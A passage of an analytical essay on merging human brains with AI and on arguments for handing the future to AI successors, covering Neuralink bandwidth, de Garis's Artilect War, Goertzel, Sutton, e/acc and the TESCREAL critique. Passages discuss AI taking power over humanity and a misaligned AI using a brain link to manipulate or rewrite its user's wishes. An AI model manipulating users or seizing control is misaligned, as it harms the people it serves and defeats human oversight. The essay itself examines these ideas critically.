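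The best-known experiment in sharing thoughts is BrainNet, which University of Washington researchers published in 2019. Two people watched a game resembling Tetris and decided whether a block should rotate. Sensors on their scalps picked up each decision, and for "yes", a magnetic pulse to a third person's head made that person see a flash of light. The third person, who couldn't see where the block had to fit, made the right move about 81 per cent of the time. The link carried only one yes or no at a time, which the receiver had to interpret like any other signal, so it was far from a shared mind.

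Nobody knows how to do much better. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brains, unlike computers, have no common file format. Each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, so one person's pattern for "grandmother" would mean nothing in somebody else's brain.

### Is the channel too narrow?

We can check Musk's argument against estimates of how fast people use information. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister looked at a wide range of tasks and usually got about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, hits ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. Speech is similar. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates of 39 bits per second for the sounds and 13 for the words.

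A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it chooses among 100,000 tokens, each carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, so 100 tokens a second carry at most about 1,700 bits. The model would reach that maximum only if every token were equally likely. A fairer comparison counts one bit per letter, as for the typist. At about four letters per token, the model then produces about 400 bits per second, 40 times as much as the typist.

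| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Neuralink speech participant, at one bit per letter | about 6 |
| Typing and most other human tasks | about 10 |
| Neuralink's cursor record | 11.32 |
| Spoken words | about 13 |
| Model writing 100 tokens a second, at one bit per letter | about 400 |
| The same model, upper limit | about 1,700 |
| One retina | about 10,000,000 |

Antipov (2026) reports in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила* that Neuralink announced its cursor record in October 2026 and said the rate was higher than most people without a motor impairment achieve. He cautions that laboratories' scores are hard to compare because they use different tasks. In Neuralink's test, people click on squares in a grid. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* gives the company's best score as 17.1 bits per second, by an employee on a 35-by-35 grid. Picking one of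 that grid's 1,225 squares conveys about 10 bits, so the score means fewer than two correct clicks a second.

For Arbaugh, the channel was the limit. Before the operation he tapped a screen with a stick in his mouth, and the implant freed him from it. Most people have working hands, and for them the brain seems to be the limit. One retina sends about 10 million bits per second, roughly 25,000 times the model's output of 400 bits per second. The model writes about 4,500 words a minute, and people can see words that fast, but most read only around 240 a minute because they can't understand them any faster.

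Zheng and Meister therefore doubt that more electrodes would help Musk much. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) retells their view half in jest: they expect that somebody with a far better Neuralink might communicate about as fast as they would over the phone.

Paradromics' *Clinical Study* reports over 200 bits per second for the company's implant. Paradromics got that rate by playing sounds to sheep and decoding which ones they had heard. The result shows that electrodes can carry more than 10 bits per second, but not that anybody can make decisions that fast.

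*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* offers a better reply, noting that the existing estimates all come from people using their natural bodies on fixed tasks. A new channel might suit some thoughts better. A witness can picture a face in a moment but needs minutes to describe it, and an implant that read the picture could save most of that time. Still, much of the extra information would be things the person had not decided to send. People mostly choose their words, but if an implant sent 10,000 bits per second, software would have to decide which of their passing thoughts counted as instructions.

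Musk also assumes that a faster connection to AI would give people control over it. A president needs only a single bit to communicate a veto, but the hard part is deciding whether to veto the law. If an AI does a year's work overnight, its owner needs to understand the results in the morning, and a faster way to give orders won't help much with that.

### Would merged humans keep up?

The physicist Max Tegmark doubts that the first route to advanced AI will be modelled on the brain. In *Life 3.0* (2017), he discussed cyborgs and uploaded minds and noted that engineers built a convincing mechanical bird only in 2011, more than a century after the Wright brothers flew. Evolution had to make brains that grow, repair themselves and run on little food. An engineer who wants intelligence can ignore those constraints. Tegmark was writing mainly about copying brains, but his point applies at least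 as well to implants, which have to work with a living brain as it is.

Kurzweil himself expects AGI to come first, in 2029, and the link to the brain some years later. His best reply would be that the order doesn't matter, because AGI will help to build the link. This is plausible, since Neuralink has already trained an AI model on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings, and Antipov reports that some users now calibrate their implants for ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day. But if people need AGI to build the link, they must first survive AGI without it. Merging could not then be what makes AI safe, though it might still be a good thing to do once AI is safe.

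In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom objects that the brain would be the slow part of any merged system. Sending it more data would help little unless the parts that interpret the data also improved, and those parts make up most of the brain. Engineers who replaced that much would in effect have built an artificial general intelligence, which could run just as well outside a skull. He adds that surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, while a healthy person can get most of the benefits from a screen.

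Musk answers that the cortex already spends a great deal of effort satisfying the older parts of the brain, which produce hunger, fear and desire and are much less clever. AI could similarly be a third layer that serves the other two, and the human part would not need to be fast as long as it set the goals. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* also expresses hope about fusing people with machines, and says it is hard to imagine how humans will keep their grasp on the world without it.

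Musk's idea of AI as a third layer of the brain is the best argument for merging, because it explains how a slow part can stay in charge of a fast one. But the cortex and the older brain evolved together and die together. An AI in a data centre would survive its user and might also serve millions of other people and a company's shareholders, so it would work for the user only if somebody had built it to.

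In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, argued that the range of possible minds is enormous and that an AI's goals depend on how people build it. Greater intelligence doesn't make an AI kind, and neither would a link to a brain, so engineers would have to solve the alignment problem for the AI half of a merged person just as they would for an AI on its own. Yudkowsky does not object to making people smarter, and wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised if enhanced humans arrived in time to build safe AI. But he thought building AI from scratch would be easier than greatly enhancing human brains, just as building a 747 from scratch is easier than inflating a bird to the size of one.

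An advocate of merging could reply that the link would help with alignment. An AI that could read its user's reactions directly would have much better evidence of what the user wanted than typed instructions give it. It might notice unease that the user had not yet put into words, which could help a well-meaning AI avoid mistakes. But an AI with the wrong goals could use the same evidence to manipulate the user. A link that could also write to the brain would be more dangerous still, because such an AI could change the user's wishes to fit its own. Kurzweil looks forward to people being unable to tell which of their thoughts come from the AI, but they would then also be unable to tell whether it was manipulating them.

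### What Americans think of brain chips

In a November 2021 survey, published in March 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 US adults about computer chip implants in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Fifty-six per cent thought widespread use would be a bad idea for society, 13 per cent thought it would be a good idea, and 31 per cent weren't sure. Seventy-eight per cent would not want an implant themselves, and 20 per cent would.

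Medical uses were far more popular. In the same survey, 77 per cent favoured implants to help paralysed people move, and 64 per cent favoured implants to counter mental decline in old age. Neuralink has so far worked on medical uses, but Musk's argument about keeping up with AI requires healthy people to want implants, which was a less popular use. Pew did the survey more than two years before Arbaugh's operation, so some people may have changed their minds after seeing what he can do.

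Pew asked about a chip that would improve a person's own thinking, not about joining a collective mind. Someone might want to think faster but still refuse to share a mind with billions of strangers.

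## Handing the future to AI successors

Musk and Altman want to merge human brains with AI so that people can keep their place in the world. Some AI researchers think people should be willing to give that place up. They think machines may rightly outgrow humanity, much as children outlive their parents. Unlike integration, succession needn't give people any part in the result, and its supporters could count the future as a success even if no humans were in it.

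### De Garis and the Artilect War

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who spent his career trying to build artificial brains, predicted in *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989) that which species should dominate the planet would probably become the main issue in global politics. He also called for a world conference on the question. He developed the idea in a book, *The Artilect War* (2005), and a 2008 paper with the same title.

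An artilect, short for "artificial intellect", is a machine of godlike intelligence. In the 2008 paper *The Artilect War*, de Garis estimates that the brain processes 10¹⁶ bits per second, based on 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each and 10 bits per second per connection. A handheld computer that stored one bit on every atom and switched each in a millionth of a billionth of a second would process about 10⁴⁰ bits per second, a trillion trillion times as many as the brain. He expected computers to store a bit per atom by about 2020, which didn't happen. But his political argument depends only on machines much cleverer than people, and those no longer seem far-fetched.

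He expects humanity to split into three camps. Cosmists want to build artilects and feel something like religious awe at the prospect. Terrans want to stop them, because an artilect might come to see people as pests. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains.

In his scenario, household robots get smarter with every model until their owners start to worry. By then the robot industry is the world's largest, and the US and China each fear that the other will build better robot soldiers, so nobody can easily stop developing them. Political parties form around the three camps. Assassins kill the heads of robot companies, and saboteurs burn down factories. The Terrans realise they can win only before artilects exist. They plan to seize a world government and exterminate the Cosmists and Cyborgs, because they think millions of deaths are better than human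 extinction. The Cosmists expect this and arm themselves, and the war kills billions.

De Garis gets this death toll by extending a graph of war deaths. He puts the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million, and projects billions for the late twenty-first century. Three wars are a weak basis for a forecast, and the graph leaves out the decades since 1945, when weapons became far deadlier but no war killed as many people as the Second World War.

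He adds that when he asks his lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, they split roughly evenly, usually no further apart than 60 to 40. But people who attend lectures on artilects are hardly typical, and a show of hands doesn't measure how many of them would be willing to kill over the issue.

### Could the two sides compromise or separate?

War would follow only if the two sides could neither compromise nor keep apart, and the assumption that they could do neither is the weakest step in the argument. One compromise would be for everybody to become a Cyborg. In a 2001 version of the book, de Garis calls this naive, because it would only work if all of humanity upgraded at the same rate. He calculates that a computer the size of a grain of sugar could outdo the brain trillions of times over. He thinks a mother who put one in her baby's head would have replaced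 the baby with an artilect in disguise. Terrans would hate Cyborgs as much as they hated artilects, and would grow more paranoid because they couldn't easily tell Cyborgs from people.

This treats the choice as one between no upgrade and an enormous one. People could instead limit how far anybody goes, and de Garis's own Terrans enforce worldwide legal limits on machine intelligence. He calls the decision binary because building artilects at all means accepting some risk of extinction. But the size of the risk matters, and people who disagree about a machine can still bargain over when to build it and how capable it may be. De Garis himself favored a compromise of this kind, since he wanted research to continue until machines threatened to become much smarter than people, and humanity to decide then. His Terrans object that a machine could suddenly become superintelligent during factory tests.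 That is a good reason to set the limits low, but people could still agree on them.

The Cosmists could also leave for space. Hal Finney recalled in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997) that the roboticist Hans Moravec thought this would bring temporary stability, because the AIs would leave the Earth alone while they developed. De Garis expects the Terrans to pursue them, spying on the colonies and destroying any that declare independence, because artilects could return from any distance.

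De Garis is right that distance alone would not make the Terrans safe. But people who fear annihilation don't always strike first. He compares the artilect dispute to the one between capitalism and communism, in which the two superpowers never fought a full-scale war against each other. A defender of de Garis could reply that the Terrans would permanently lose their chance to win once artilects existed. The United States had a similar chance from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Some people urged it to attack before the Soviet Union had its own, but it didn't. Having limited time to win makes war more likely, but that doesn't support de Garis's claim that war is almost certain.

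In private de Garis is a Cosmist. He imagines an alien who visits Earth three billion years ago and alters every bacterium so that none can evolve into a larger creature. The alien would have prevented Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, and de Garis fears that a ban on artilects would prevent something as far above us as the symphony is above bacteria. We are descended from the winners in this story, as we are in Bach's story about photosynthesis.

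### Goertzel's gentler Cosmism

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and a friend of de Garis, shares de Garis's hopes but is much more optimistic about a peaceful outcome. In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), he lists ten convictions adapted from the futurist Giulio Prisco. According to the list, humans will merge with technology at an increasing pace. Some will remain human with many more options, while others will become new kinds of intelligence. Some people who upload their minds will merge with each other and with AIs. Prisco explained that "will" here expresses an intention, not a claim of inevitability.

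Goertzel's three main values are joy, growth and choice, for all sentient beings. *Joy, Growth and Choice* (2009), a blog draft of part of the manifesto, defines growth as the creation of new patterns out of old ones. In the book, he says a core part of joy is the feeling of separate things coming together. He thinks that all pain comes from separateness, but also that joy requires it, because things that are already one cannot come together. If he is right, merging into a planetary mind would be joyful while it was happening, but the finished mind would have to find something else to join in order to feel joy again.

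Goertzel says Cosmism does not advocate human extinction, because abolishing people by force would violate the value of choice. "Legacy humans" could stay as they are, provided they did not diminish the joy, growth and choice of others. But if forced to choose, he would prefer a joyful, free world without humans to a static, fascist one run by them. He thinks this choice is very unlikely to arise, because humans will be too weak to disturb what greater minds are doing. That is poor reassurance, since people that weak could not insist on their right to choose. Goertzel admits that human welfare would be very hard to guarantee. He has more confidence in a gradual, peaceful ascent for those who want one.

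Goertzel wants to build AGI anyway because of who else might build it. He says that if a benevolent committee controlled technology, humanity should manage it very differently. But many groups are developing it without coordination, some of them for military purposes, so he thinks there is a strong argument for moving quickly toward beneficial uses. He also asks whether humanity needs an "AI babysitter". In *A Beneficial AGI Manifesto* (November 2023), he wrote that he was actively working to create such an AI. But every laboratory can make the same argument about its rivals. If they all do, the race speeds up while each believes it is making the world safer.

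Goertzel doubts that de Garis's war will happen but can't rule it out. In his profile *Hugo de Garis*, he suspects that another world war would be about religion, money and national pride. The manifesto also includes Kurzweil's retort that a war between supporters and opponents of advanced technology would be very short, because the supporters would have much better weapons. This doesn't really answer de Garis, whose Terrans oppose artilects rather than all technology and plan to take over a government with modern weapons.

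Goertzel's Cosmism is only loosely connected to the Russian kind. He chose the word for lack of a better one and found the earlier uses compatible with his own. He dates the term to the mid-1800s, more than a century before the label "Russian cosmism" appeared. The two share several goals, including settling space and bringing back the dead, which in Goertzel's list would be done by "copying them to the future". But Fedorov's common task was compulsory, whereas Goertzel makes choice a basic value. *Knocking on Heaven's door*, a book chapter on both kinds, quotes a description of modern cosmism as a "laid-back" transhumanism that people can hold without committing to AGI or mind uploading.

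### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards. In June 2023, as Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it may be desirable and even necessary to grant advanced AI autonomy one day. The next month, in a talk called *AI Succession*, he said that people should prepare for succession but not fear it. In 2025 he set out his argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in four premises:

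1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. Patel accepted all four premises, but the first and last are open to question. Countries can restrain a technology together without a world government. Most have joined a treaty banning biological weapons, for example. But the Soviet Union violated that treaty for years, and a ban on superintelligence might have to hold indefinitely.

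The fourth premise fits relations between species better than relations between people, because voters, owners and armies often control people who are cleverer than they are. Controlling a machine far more intelligent than all of them would be much harder, so the premise becomes more plausible as the gap in intelligence grows. Because Sutton includes augmented humans, someone could accept his conclusion and still hope that merged humans like Kurzweil's would hold power.

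He also gives reasons to welcome succession. In his history of the universe, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now designing minds. Parents can make children without understanding how intelligence works, but Sutton thinks we will understand the minds we design and so be able to improve them in new ways. De Garis instead expects engineers to evolve artilects by making random changes and keeping whatever works, without knowing why it works. Current AI is closer to de Garis's description, because engineers design the training but understand only part of what it produces.

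Sutton told Patel that we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and be proud of them. Patel replied that kinship is little reason to hand over the future, because the Nazis were human too and nobody should want to hand it to them. He would rather give AIs good values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, just as parents try to teach their children good values without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether any values are universal, but he agreed that change should be voluntary. This seems hard to reconcile with his view that succession is inevitable, because if it will happen whatever people want, it will be imposed on those who don't want it.

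### Accelerating on principle

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and whose members want AI to develop as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and co-founder who posts as Beff Jezos, bases the case on thermodynamics. Matter with energy flowing through it can settle into forms that absorb the energy and spread it out as heat. Living things do this well, civilisations do it better, and advanced AI could do it better still. Verdon concludes that the universe favours the growth of intelligence and that people should help it along, whether or not the intelligence is biological.

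The physics behind this is real but more limited. A microscopic process that releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as the same process running backwards, where k is Boltzmann's constant. If Q is ten times kT, the factor is about 22,000. But the formula only compares a process with its own reverse, so it doesn't show that the processes that release the most heat are the most likely to happen.

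Even if such a tendency existed, that would not make it good. A library fire releases far more heat than the readers do, but it isn't better for that reason. Bach starts from similar physics but wants us to hold off entropy for as long as possible. He and Verdon are describing the same process, since living things keep themselves ordered by creating disorder around them, and the physics is no basis for choosing whether to value the order or the disorder.

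The movement also hopes that competing AIs will keep each other in check, as companies and governments do now. Bach had joked on Twitter about two imaginary AIs from safety debates, one that turns everything into paperclips and one that punishes anyone who didn't help to create it. If they fought each other forever, he joked, we could enjoy free paperclips and a beautiful afterlife. But he told Fridman that the movement's hope was "a very beautiful position" but probably wrong, because he expects AIs to merge into one.

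Sutton gives a reason to think they might not. He warned Patel that an AI that absorbs what its copies have learned could also absorb viruses or hidden goals that take it over. AIs worried about this would avoid merging too readily with strangers. But competition wouldn't necessarily protect humans either. In the late nineteenth century, the European powers kept each other in check and still divided most of Africa among themselves.

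### From inevitable to good

In *The future of AI* (2026), Sutton says that if AI is the inevitable next step in the universe's development, people should embrace it with courage and pride. But being inevitable doesn't make something worth celebrating, though it is a reason to prepare. Sutton himself accepts that some kinds of succession would be bad, so if people can influence which kind happens, it is very important that they try.

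Sutton told Patel that we should try to make the future good, but he called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that it go the way one person wants. That criticism applies at least as much to the people building the successors, because someone who creates a superintelligence that takes over has decided the future for everyone else, far more drastically than someone who asks for a delay.

The successors might also not be conscious. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a civilisation full of technological marvels with nobody left to enjoy them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. In such a world, designed machines could still design other machines, as Sutton expects, and use ever more energy, as e/acc wants. But it would fail Bach's and Goertzel's standards, because nobody would be there to feel joy.

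Goertzel might reply that everything is at least slightly aware, a view called panpsychism. But if even a stone is slightly aware, we can't infer from a machine civilisation's awareness that it would enjoy anything. Consciousness also wouldn't be enough to make a future with AI successors good, because they might suffer terribly or care only about paperclips.

De Garis's Cosmists can dismiss such doubts because they value one artilect as much as a trillion trillion people. At that rate, a one-in-a-trillion chance that a single artilect's life mattered would outweigh the lives of all 8 billion people by more than 100 to 1. A number this large makes almost any doubt irrelevant, so it needs a strong defence. It happens to match de Garis's ratio of computing speeds, but speed alone doesn't make a computer valuable in itself.

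### The TESCREAL critique

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres see such visions as part of a larger ideology. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that seven related movements drive the race to build AGI:

- Transhumanism.
- Extropianism, an early branch of transhumanism that sought unlimited growth.
- Singularitarianism, which expects superintelligence to transform the world and wants to bring that about.
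- Cosmism of Goertzel's kind.
- Rationalism, an online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings.
- Effective altruism, which tries to use evidence to do the most good.
- Longtermism, which makes the far future a moral priority.

Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies, which includes transhumanism, back to eugenics. Early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and governments forcibly sterilised people. They argue that transhumanists kept the goal of a better kind of human but changed the methods. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was also president of the British Eugenics Society.

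They also argue that the pursuit of AGI concentrates power among those who build it and harms people alive now, such as badly paid workers who label data. They add that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and they want engineers to build narrower systems for defined tasks instead.

James Hughes, a transhumanist sociologist, and Eli Sennesh had objected to the label in 2023, when Torres and Gebru were already using it. They said it lumped rival views together and ignored left-wing transhumanists. The rivalries are real. Yudkowsky wants to stop the race to superintelligence, and e/acc took its name as a jab at effective altruism. But the movements share people and ideas. Goertzel wrote in his manifesto that he was on the board of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ and had been research director of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. He thought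 the various futurist movements were all getting at the same network of ideas in their own ways.

Critics also object that the origin of an idea doesn't make it wrong. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, and their methods still work. An idea's origin is at most a reason to check whether it has the same faults. One fault of eugenics was that it ranked people's lives by their abilities, and de Garis's Cosmists openly do this when they value an artilect above a trillion trillion humans. That is a serious objection to their case for succession, and would be even if eugenics had never existed. It could also apply to brain merger if people with implants came to regard everyone else as inferior, but it has little force against an implant that lets a paralysed person use a computer.

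The charge of neglecting people now alive is weaker against merger, because they too would be affected if AI replaced humanity soon. The charge of self-interest is stronger. Altman, for example, recommends merging and co-founded Merge Labs, which aims to make it possible. This doesn't show he is wrong, but it is a good reason not to take his word for it.
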